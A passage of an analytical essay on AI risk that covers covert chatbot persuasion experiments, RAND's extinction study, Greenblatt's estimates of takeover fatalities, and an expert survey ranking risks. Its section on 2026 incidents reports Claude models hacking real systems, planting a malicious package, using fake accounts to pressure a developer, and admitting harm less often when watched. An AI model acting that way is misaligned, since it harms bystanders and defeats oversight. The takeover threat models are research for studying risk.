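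For the next eight weeks, the researchers secretly told some participants' chatbots to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. These chatbots were told to raise the subject only when it fitted the conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

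Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that the open conversation would shift a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, and the hidden persuasion by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

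After five weeks, only a third of the hidden campaign's targets had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's version of the service. Even then, 40% never saw it mentioned. Those who did usually saw a brief aside, and people whose conversations offered more openings for the subject were no more persuaded than the rest.

The comparison probably makes open persuasion look stronger than it is, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the single conversation immediately afterward. If that effect faded as much as the AI's effect did in the British experiments, where about 14% remained after several months, it would fall to about 0.05 standard deviations, close to the hidden campaign's 0.034. The hidden campaign's effect might fade too. But if open persuasion is mostly temporary, the largest effects in this research are a poor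 guide to how much AI will change public opinion permanently.

Other features of the experiment could also have made the result too low. The instructions were deliberately mild, the participants knew they were in a study, and nobody had trained the AI specifically to persuade. A less scrupulous company could make its AI push harder, but users would then be more likely to notice.

### Do these experiments show that trust is eroding?

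Neither experiment measured whether people came to trust courts, newspapers, elections or one another less. Velez and colleagues did measure trust in the chatbot, and found that the targets of hidden persuasion trusted it about as much as everyone else did. But those targets were slightly more likely to find it biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that manipulated its users might therefore lose some of them, which gives it a commercial reason not to manipulate them.

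The experiments are better evidence of how trust could erode. If false claims persuade as well as true ones and readers can't tell the difference, the accuracy of political argument will depend heavily on whoever builds and instructs the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Trust could also suffer without anyone being persuaded, if people who know a chatbot might have secret instructions begin to doubt its honest answers.

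The same persuasive ability can also help people agree on facts. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than either of the two they found themselves. The experiments show that AI can be unusually persuasive, for truth or falsehood, once someone is listening. It would take long-running surveys to tell whether the public as a whole is agreeing less on facts, and even then it would be hard to separate the effect of AI from that of social media and ordinary politics.

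### Could many smaller harms add up to a collapse?

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, disputes the assumption made so far that social harms are survivable. The paper distinguishes two kinds of risk. In the familiar *decisive* kind, a single abrupt event, such as an AI takeover, causes an existential catastrophe. In the *accumulative* kind, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment is also slow, but it doesn't require such a shock.

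Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Governments watch everyone, and household devices are full of security holes. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and old propaganda turns them against one another. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

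The early part of this chain is the most believable. Unemployment can feed anger, and distrust makes any emergency response, such as an evacuation, harder to manage. But societies also repair themselves. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, regulators introduced new curbs on trading. Harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than people fix them. That could happen if AI advances quickly, but it is much less likely at the slower pace Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

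The argument is weaker on the trigger. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could be enough to cause disaster once society is fragile, but the story relies on simultaneous attacks that black out much of the world. Such an attack might be catastrophic even for a healthy society, so the story doesn't show how much of the disaster comes from the accumulated harms and how much from the attack.

The last step, from collapse to permanent collapse, has the least support. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilizations have fallen without ending humanity, but argues that the modern world is so connected that a failure in one place spreads everywhere, as when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads, but the disruption was not permanent. Close connections can also speed up recovery, because an undamaged region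 can send food, engineers and spare parts to a damaged one.

In Kasirzadeh's chain, each failure makes the next more likely, but nobody has measured by how much. Kasirzadeh calls for computer models that simulate these interactions and for early-warning signals that would show when a society is approaching its limit. Until researchers have them, accumulative collapse is a possibility with some plausible parts, no better supported by evidence than the takeover scenarios whose probabilities the critics distrust.

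Loi and colleagues propose a similar chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and a divided world can't deal with threats to its existence. They call this about as plausible as a disaster caused by misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor consider social harms unlikely to be existential but still extremely serious, which is easier to defend. Lost livelihoods and a broken public debate would be serious harms even if no collapse followed, and anyone who ranks them first because they might lead to collapse is treating the collapse as the worst outcome.

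### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers, though it added that it could not rule out catastrophic risks. The argument is that attention is limited, so time spent on extinction is taken away from biased software and lost jobs.

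Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 from the UK and the rest from the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated different effects of AI.

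The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points, whereas the distraction theory predicts that they would fall. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

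In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of effects they were testing. It did not reappear in the larger third experiment, where the difference was a statistically insignificant 0.11 points in the opposite direction. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

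However, the participants in these experiments were members of the public taking paid surveys. Unlike a legislator with time for one hearing or a foundation with a fixed budget, they could rate two problems highly without having to choose between them. The experiments also measured responses to a few headlines, and years of news coverage and lobbying might have a different effect.

For funders and legislators, the evidence is mostly circumstantial. Loi and colleagues report that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. They also describe a fellowship it ran that placed someone in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about extreme risks have money and access, but not that they displaced work on harms such as discrimination, because the money might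 otherwise have gone to fighting malaria or improving the welfare of farm animals.

Legislators stayed interested in AI after the 2023 statement on extinction. US state legislatures alone considered 700 AI-related bills in 2024, by Narayanan and Kapoor's count, but that total doesn't separate bills about extreme risks from bills about everyday ones. A proper test would compare how much time and money governments and foundations gave to each kind of risk before and after extinction became a prominent concern, and try to estimate what they would have given without that concern.

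Even if attention were unlimited, the two sides would disagree about some policies. Both can support requiring companies to disclose how they test their models, or legal protection for whistleblowers. But someone who fears superintelligence may want to ban companies from publishing powerful models for anyone to download, while Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favor such releases because they spread power and help defenders. A government considering that ban has to decide which danger it considers more serious.

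## Whether AI could kill everyone, and whether a takeover would

Anyone weighing extinction against other AI dangers has to answer two questions that people often merge. Could an AI physically kill every human, given how many people there are and how widely they are scattered? And if AI systems had already taken over, would they do it? Someone can think an AI could kill everyone and still doubt it would have a reason to.

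### RAND's study of extinction scenarios

RAND, an American think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. The team then tried to disprove it.

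The standard was strict because, according to Vermeer, a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and one that killed 99.9999% would still leave about 8,000.

The team examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not cause extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all usable farmland, and some people would probably survive the nuclear winter that followed.

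RAND judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat. Natural plagues have never come close to causing human extinction, but the team thought engineered diseases probably could. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and the AI would have to reach them in some other way.

Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. RAND found that enough of these gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI could arrange their production without international monitors stopping it. This finding comes closest to refuting the team's hypothesis. Vermeer concludes overall that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction.

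In every scenario, the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going without people, since finishing off the survivors would take more work after society had collapsed.

RAND concluded that the attempt would fail unless the AI met all four requirements. Vermeer adds that developers could plausibly build an AI that meets all four, perhaps without meaning to. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarizes the result as showing that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. This could change, because three of the four requirements are abilities that could improve.

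Vermeer nevertheless opposes halting AI development, because that would mean giving up large benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics and funding AI safety research. These precautions are sensible even if AI never threatens anyone's survival. They would do much less good after a takeover, because people would no longer control how the restrictions were enforced.

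### Does extinction require a murderous goal?

The most disputable item on RAND's list is the objective of causing extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all people by who intends those deaths: governments, other institutions such as companies, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody.

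Their example of an unintended catastrophe is gradual disempowerment taken to its extreme. Robots become workers, then legal persons, and finally the main producers and consumers in the world economy. Farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels, pollution that doesn't affect machines poisons people, and most of the survivors starve.

Even the deliberate killing in their other stories need not be aimed at everyone. In one, rival governments program their drone armies to strike back automatically whenever an enemy crosses a line. One violation triggers another until a world war kills almost everybody, though each government wanted only to defend itself.

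These stories show that RAND's first requirement is too narrow for AI-driven catastrophes in general. Vermeer may be right that none of his three scenarios could happen by accident, but that claim doesn't cover an economy that stops feeding people. However, Critch and Tsimerman count the death of *almost* everyone, which RAND does not. A few thousand farmers might survive on land the robot economy didn't use. Critch and Tsimerman also give no probabilities and leave out falling birth rates, which could end the species without anyone being killed.

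### No deadline after a takeover

RAND's requirements of persuasion and secrecy apply to an AI working against people who are still in charge. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that studies such dangers, replied that an AI would more likely take control first. Conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the German air force bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. Once in control, an AI could kill people by any method and take as long as it liked, so a community that had survived a pandemic by sealing itself off would have no lasting protection.

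The example also shows the limit of the reply. Most Dutch people survived the occupation, but after the surrender the occupiers had enough control to kill the people they chose to, and they murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews.

The Observatory also objects that RAND studied only three methods, when a superintelligence might think of others. That is a fair criticism of any claim to have covered every possibility. But nobody can estimate how well an unknown method would work, and any such method would still have to reach people on every inhabited continent.

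If an AI permanently held all power, most of the obstacles RAND identified would disappear, because the AI would already control the factories and have nobody to hide from. It would still have to run everything without human workers, and it would need either a reason to kill people or too little reason to spare them.

### How Greenblatt reaches 25% extinction and 50% dead

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI systems took over. He guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction, and that on average about half of the people alive would die. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the figures are most useful for seeing which assumptions matter.

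He counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years. He counts as death some changes that leave the body alive, such as altering a person's mind so much, without consent, that they effectively become someone else. He does not count "uploading" (scanning a brain and running it as software) if the person would accept it after thinking it over.

Greenblatt considers three ways AI could kill people. The first is industrial expansion that makes the Earth uninhabitable, as in MIRI's argument. The second is active hostility. An AI might end up with a strange preference about people in particular, because they feature heavily in its training, or it might harm them to put pressure on someone who cared about them. The third is the takeover itself, because killing people might help the AI gain or keep power.

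| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| Active hostility | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | no figure; on average 25% of people die | 5% |

The figures for the takeover assume that industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that an average of 35% of people die from all causes together. The expected share of people killed is therefore

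0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51.

He does not think this number should change many decisions. A takeover would leave any survivors disempowered, and he considers it very bad whether extinction follows 10% or 90% of the time. The number matters more for ranking outcomes, because most people who fear extinction from AI have a takeover in mind, and by his estimate extinction is not the most likely result of one.

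### Why a tiny motive might save people

Industrial expansion is the largest item in the estimate. Greenblatt agrees with MIRI that this expansion would kill everyone if the AI had no motive to keep people alive, but disagrees about how strong that motive would have to be. He thinks sparing people would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. For an AI that went on to settle other galaxies, he estimates that this would mean giving up well under a billionth of everything it would eventually own.

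An AI might do little to protect people. It might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or save only uploads of their minds, which Greenblatt thinks might take as little as a trillionth of its resources.

He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a tiny motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. The chance that the motive exists and works is

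0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.

A tiny motive could fail if the AI were too impatient to accept even a month's delay, or if several AI systems were racing one another and none could slow down without falling behind. The AI might also never get around to acting on it, as people neglect small, easy wishes unrelated to what they are busy with. Greenblatt then allows for a 30% chance that the AI cares much more than this, and for the possibility that it doesn't want to expand quickly. These adjustments lower his estimate of the chance of mass death from expansion to about 25%.

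The 85% figure matters most, and it has two sources. The AI might care slightly about people for its own reasons, or someone else might reward it for sparing them. That someone could be an alien civilization the AI expects to meet, or a partner in "acausal trade", a proposed kind of bargain in which two parties never communicate but each does what the other would want because it predicts the other will do the same. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that trade accounts for about 60% of his expectation that the AI would have a tiny motive to spare people.

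The 85% estimate relies heavily on traders nobody has ever observed. In the same discussion, he puts the chance that an AI would care enough of its own accord at about 35%. Using that figure instead raises the chance that the motive is missing or too weak from 32% to 72%. One reader gives no more than a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little for any reason, including aliens. At 15%, the chance that the motive is missing or too weak is 88%, which is close to what MIRI's researchers expect.

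### Would an AI care even slightly?

Another commenter thinks the argument confuses having a slight preference with being willing to spend a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, yet always choose one more galaxy over the people. Giving up even a billionth of its resources might mean giving up a whole galaxy.

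Greenblatt replies that one kind of caring scales with wealth. Even people who try to maximize total happiness would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, or exterminate aliens to take their planet, if sparing them meant giving up so little. He thinks respect for what existing beings want is fairly natural for an AI to develop, though not guaranteed.

Critics answer that he is generalizing from one species. Humans evolved in groups whose members had to deal with one another repeatedly, and nobody knows whether AI training produces the same respect. One critic argues that developers who could expect an AI to have this attitude would already have solved 90% of the alignment problem.

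An AI that acts on faint preferences could also harm people. It may have a faint preference for a more beautiful or orderly Earth, and pursue it in ways that kill the Earth's inhabitants. It might satisfy a wish for human company with a substitute that takes fewer resources, as a child might accept a stuffed toy in place of a pet. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with their example of the AI that values symmetry.

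The peach example is more convincing than the 85% it answers, because it shows that a preference can be real and still never affect a decision. But it does not show that AI systems will have preferences of that kind. Developers train current models partly on human writing and judgments, so the models may pick up the proportional kind of caring.

### Killing to win

Even an AI that wished people well might kill them during the takeover, because sparing them would raise its risk of losing. Accepting that risk would mean sacrificing far more than a billionth of what the AI stood to gain. Greenblatt thinks a weaker AI could be more dangerous, since people fighting back would be a greater threat to it. Earlier failed takeover attempts could also kill many people.

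Some commenters consider this the most likely route to extinction. Greenblatt points out that human coups usually kill few people, but the commenters answer that coup leaders want subjects to govern, workers to employ or foreign customers for their oil, while an AI with enough robots would need none of these. Greenblatt's better reply is that an AI could gain power gradually. Mass killing early on would then provoke a response that the AI could have avoided. He also asks whether killing 90% of people would help an AI much more than killing 30%. If it wouldn't, the AI might still cause one of the worst disasters in history, but it would have little reason to hunt down the last survivors.

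### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, another researcher who has replied to Greenblatt, expects the death toll to be close to one extreme or the other. If the oceans were about to boil, people would resist, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Societies also tend to hold together until their defenses fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they run out of beds, and an army protects civilians until it loses.

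Levin compares the range of outcomes to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of the fatal accidents, about half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill an intermediate share, such as a third or a half. He thinks AI powerful enough to kill billions would probably be more than powerful enough to kill everyone.

He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence causes extinction or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover. For takeovers alone, he expects about 89% of people to die. That number comes out if the takeovers are the 29% and the 8%, and if half of humanity dies on average in the smaller group:

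(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.89.

On this reading, nearly all of Levin's futures with few deaths are ones in which no takeover happens. The estimate then supports the claim that a takeover would usually be fatal more than the claim that a takeover would lead to one of two extremes.

The airliner comparison is weak because passengers are all in one plane, whereas humanity is spread over the whole planet, which was RAND's reason for doubting extinction. Disasters that strike scattered populations often kill many people but not everyone. The Black Death, for example, killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people. But unlike a plague, an AI could seek out survivors, so Levin's argument about resistance is stronger than his comparison with aircraft.

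The two men also disagree less about averages than it first appears. Greenblatt's 50% is an average, and an even chance of everyone or no one dying would produce the same figure as a certainty that half of humanity dies. They differ mainly on the chance of extinction after a takeover. Greenblatt puts it at 25%, while Levin's numbers imply up to 78% (0.29 ÷ 0.37), though that includes futures in which a remnant survives.

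### What the 2026 security incidents reveal about motive

All of these estimates depend on what AI systems will care about, and the behavior of current models provides a little evidence about that. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

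The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. To test whether it could have recognized that they were real, Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognized the evidence as real in about 1% of its steps during the incident.

The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. In replays from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real about 11% of the time, rising to about 88% when the researchers strengthened the evidence for this. It went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. When the data included a line stating explicitly that the model was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays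 it looked for a simulated way to do so.

Anthropic calls the two faults recklessness (a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task) and biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on). The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise, worked with other AI systems or tried to evade oversight.

This resembles the extinction argument in that the model had no wish to hurt strangers but harmed them because they were in the way of its task. But the argument also needs an AI with lasting goals that seeks power and resists correction. Mythos 5 was trying to finish an exercise that people had given it, and it mostly stopped once the facts were beyond doubt.

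The absence of power-seeking doesn't refute the argument either, because these models had no chance of taking over, and MIRI expects a misaligned AI to behave well until it has one. Anthropic's researchers also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which can leave things out. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told they were private, and in 13% otherwise.

The incidents also do not settle whether an AI would have the tiny motive Greenblatt describes. The model stopped once it was certain that the people were real, which could reflect some concern for them or just a trained habit of staying within the rules. When it was less certain, it would not give up even one exercise to avoid the risk of harming them. A superintelligence that ruled the Earth would presumably know that people were real, so it might not have this excuse. Levin worries that AI systems may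 weigh gains and losses less carefully than Greenblatt's calculation assumes, and a model that explains away evidence fits that worry well.

A separate incident occurred in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had deliberately connected the models to the internet. UK AISI found that AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs, and that 17 of these actions came from Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places those 17 actions in nine of the 43 runs it lists. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, which is a small example of the persuasion on RAND's list. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic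 models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the British researchers were not sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

Newer models took severely harmful actions less often in Anthropic's simulated version of the task. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the British institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models becoming better at recognizing tests. Better training would mean that developers can correct a model's motives, but if the models were recognizing the tests, the results would be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

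Some evidence supports the training explanation. Anthropic found less biased reasoning in a version of Mythos 5 that had more practice at accepting failure on impossible tasks. But the company had left out some early training of this kind before release, partly because employees found the model more usable without it, and it now considers that a mistake. So it seems reasonable for Harms to doubt that developers will make good use of their ability to examine and correct AI.

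### Evidence that could change these estimates

RAND's skeptics would have most reason to worry that AI could physically kill everyone if mines, power stations and robot factories could run and repair themselves for years without people, because an AI could then survive without human workers. People worried about extinction could take some comfort if isolated communities had their own food and medicine and had practiced closing their borders, though only about disasters that fall short of a permanent takeover.

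To test motive, researchers could measure how much of its own task a model will sacrifice to spare strangers, then raise the value of the task. If the model keeps giving up the same fraction, that supports Greenblatt's view. If it gives up only a fixed amount, and so stops sparing the strangers once the task is valuable enough, that supports the commenter who brought up peaches. The test would mean little unless the model believed that the strangers were real and that nobody was watching, which is hard to arrange safely after the incidents of 2026.

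Good results in such tests would not reassure MIRI's researchers much. They would have more reason to change their minds if developers could use a model's internal workings to predict its behavior in unfamiliar situations, and if those predictions stayed accurate as models became more capable. Greenblatt should become more pessimistic if models show less concern for bystanders as training makes them better at finishing long tasks. No experiment available today could help him find out whether aliens would offer something in exchange for human survival.

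## How experts rank AI harms against one another

RAND, MIRI and Greenblatt each studied one danger closely, but a government also needs to know how that danger compares with a cyberattack or mass unemployment. Few researchers have asked experts to make this comparison, because most earlier surveys treated AI as a single risk. In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland published a survey that asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks on one scale.

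### How the study worked

The researchers ran a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which people see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. In September 2025, the experts rated the risks and could explain their ratings in writing. In October and again in November, they saw the group's ratings and comments and could revise their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

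To qualify, an expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. The group came from 37 countries, but about 79% were in North America or Europe. Only nine said they worked at a leading AI company, while more than two thirds worked at universities or other research organizations.

The 24 risks ranged from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

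The table gives three of the scale's ten areas of harm, as MIT FutureTech describes them on the study's results page.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | minor injuries at most | under $10,000 | minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | systematic voter suppression |
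| 4. Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts used the highest level that applied. The severity score is the average level, weighted by the points. An expert who gave 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points to the five levels, from lowest to highest, would produce a score of

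(0.05 × 1) + (0.15 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.30 × 4) + (0.20 × 5) = 3.45.

### The five most severe risks

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level by 2030. These five had the highest severity scores:

| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
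| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether a person misuses them or the AI uses them on its own. "Competitive dynamics" is a race in which companies or countries release unsafe systems to stay ahead. "False information" covers errors that AI spreads by accident, and deliberate propaganda has its own category.

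The category closest to an AI takeover, in which AI pursues its own goals against people's wishes, is not in the top five. Yet its estimated chance of catastrophe under business as usual was about 17%, judging by the reduction that Saeri and colleagues report under mitigation. That is higher than for false information and about the same as for competitive dynamics.

A risk can have a high chance of catastrophe but a modest severity score because the score treats every step on the scale as equal. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 50 people (level 3), and another has an even chance of doing nothing (level 1) or killing more than a million people (level 5). Both score 3, although the second has an expected death toll of over 500,000. The score therefore tends to rank harms that are almost certain to be fairly bad above harms that may never happen but would be enormous.

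Some of the experts thought misalignment was unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", according to a summary that the researchers gave the panel. Others doubted that current kinds of AI have goals. The panel disagreed most about how many points to give the catastrophic level, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization. Some people in a group may think the chance is close to zero even when the group's average is 17%.

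### How much would safeguards help?

The experts expected pragmatic mitigations to make all 24 risks less severe, lowering the typical score by 0.44 points. The chance of catastrophe fell by different amounts:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
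| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics fell by more than half, the largest proportional drop in the table. Power centralization fell the least. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* quotes one expert who called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it, and technical safeguards do little to change that.

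Saeri and colleagues say the risks with the biggest drops may be the easiest to reduce, but the experts may also have known of safeguards already under way. A risk that starts at 21% also has further to fall than one that starts at 10%. The researchers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so one expert may have imagined a new international treaty and another a few extra tests.

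Two other risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations: environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%. Environmental harm was level with weapons and cyberattacks, but only 34 people claimed expertise in it, fewer than for any other risk. Presumably few of them expected it to kill a million people by 2030, but the top level also included $100 billion in losses or devastation across a continent.

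The experts also rated who was most exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security the most vulnerable industries. They gave the most responsibility to governments and to developers of general-purpose AI. At least one expert objected to holding developers responsible when users misuse AI, comparing it to blaming knife manufacturers for stabbings.

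### Why the experts' top concerns are different

In a separate question, the researchers showed everyone all 24 risks and asked which three concerned them most over the next five years. The most common choices were:

- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts);
- power centralization (23.5%);
- disinformation and influence, meaning deliberate propaganda and surveillance (22.1%);
- loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer share basic facts (21.6%);
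- dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

Three of these are also among the five most severe risks. The biggest reported difference between the two rankings is for overreliance on AI, which came eighth among the top concerns but 20th by severity.

Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations. People choosing from the full list had to judge risks outside their fields, so they may have picked the ones they had heard about most. They may also have cared about harms the severity scale measures poorly. Someone worried that people will stop thinking for themselves, for example, would struggle to express that in deaths, dollars or the scale's other units.

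Another likely reason is that the severity question was only about how much harm would occur. A person can also be concerned about a harm because it is almost certain or because nobody else is working on it.

Neither list shows a consensus. Nearly three quarters of the experts left the leading risk out of their top three. It was picked only about twice as often as it would have been if everyone had chosen three risks at random, when 12.5% of people would have picked each one. Publicity about the study has made the order look clearer than it is. The University of Queensland (2026) told reporters that the top priorities were cyberattacks, weapons development, competitive pressures and governance failure, though governance failure is in neither top five.

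### What the ranking cannot show

The study does not show where extinction ranks, because its catastrophic level also includes far smaller disasters. An expert who sees a 20% chance of a $100 billion loss and no chance of extinction gives the same answer as one who sees a 20% chance that everyone dies. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on financial losses because they were easier to estimate.

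Discrimination is an ordinary harm that might reach the top severity level. One expert thought that even with mitigations it would be hard to keep the cost of biased AI below $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, the threshold for a catastrophe. Experts were asked about harm over the whole period and weren't told whether it had to come from a single event, so they could reasonably have disagreed about whether to add up the losses.

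The order of the top five also means very little. Their scores differ by at most 0.05 points, while mitigations changed a typical score by almost nine times as much. The intervals around their estimated chances of catastrophe all overlap, and those intervals account only for which experts happened to take part, not for errors the whole profession might share.

Experts also rated only the risks in their own fields, so different people rated each risk. The researchers suspect that people are especially worried about the subject they work on. If everyone exaggerates equally, the probabilities are too high but the order may still be right. If some fields attract more anxious people than others, the order is wrong as well. Having a small group of experts rate all 24 risks would avoid this problem, but they would know little about many of them.

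The categories also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Competitive dynamics and governance failure are better described as causes than harms, since a race between AI companies kills people only by leading to something else. A takeover that began with a rushed release could therefore fall under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities or AI pursuing its own goals. If experts divided their concern about extinction among these categories, no single one would show all of it.

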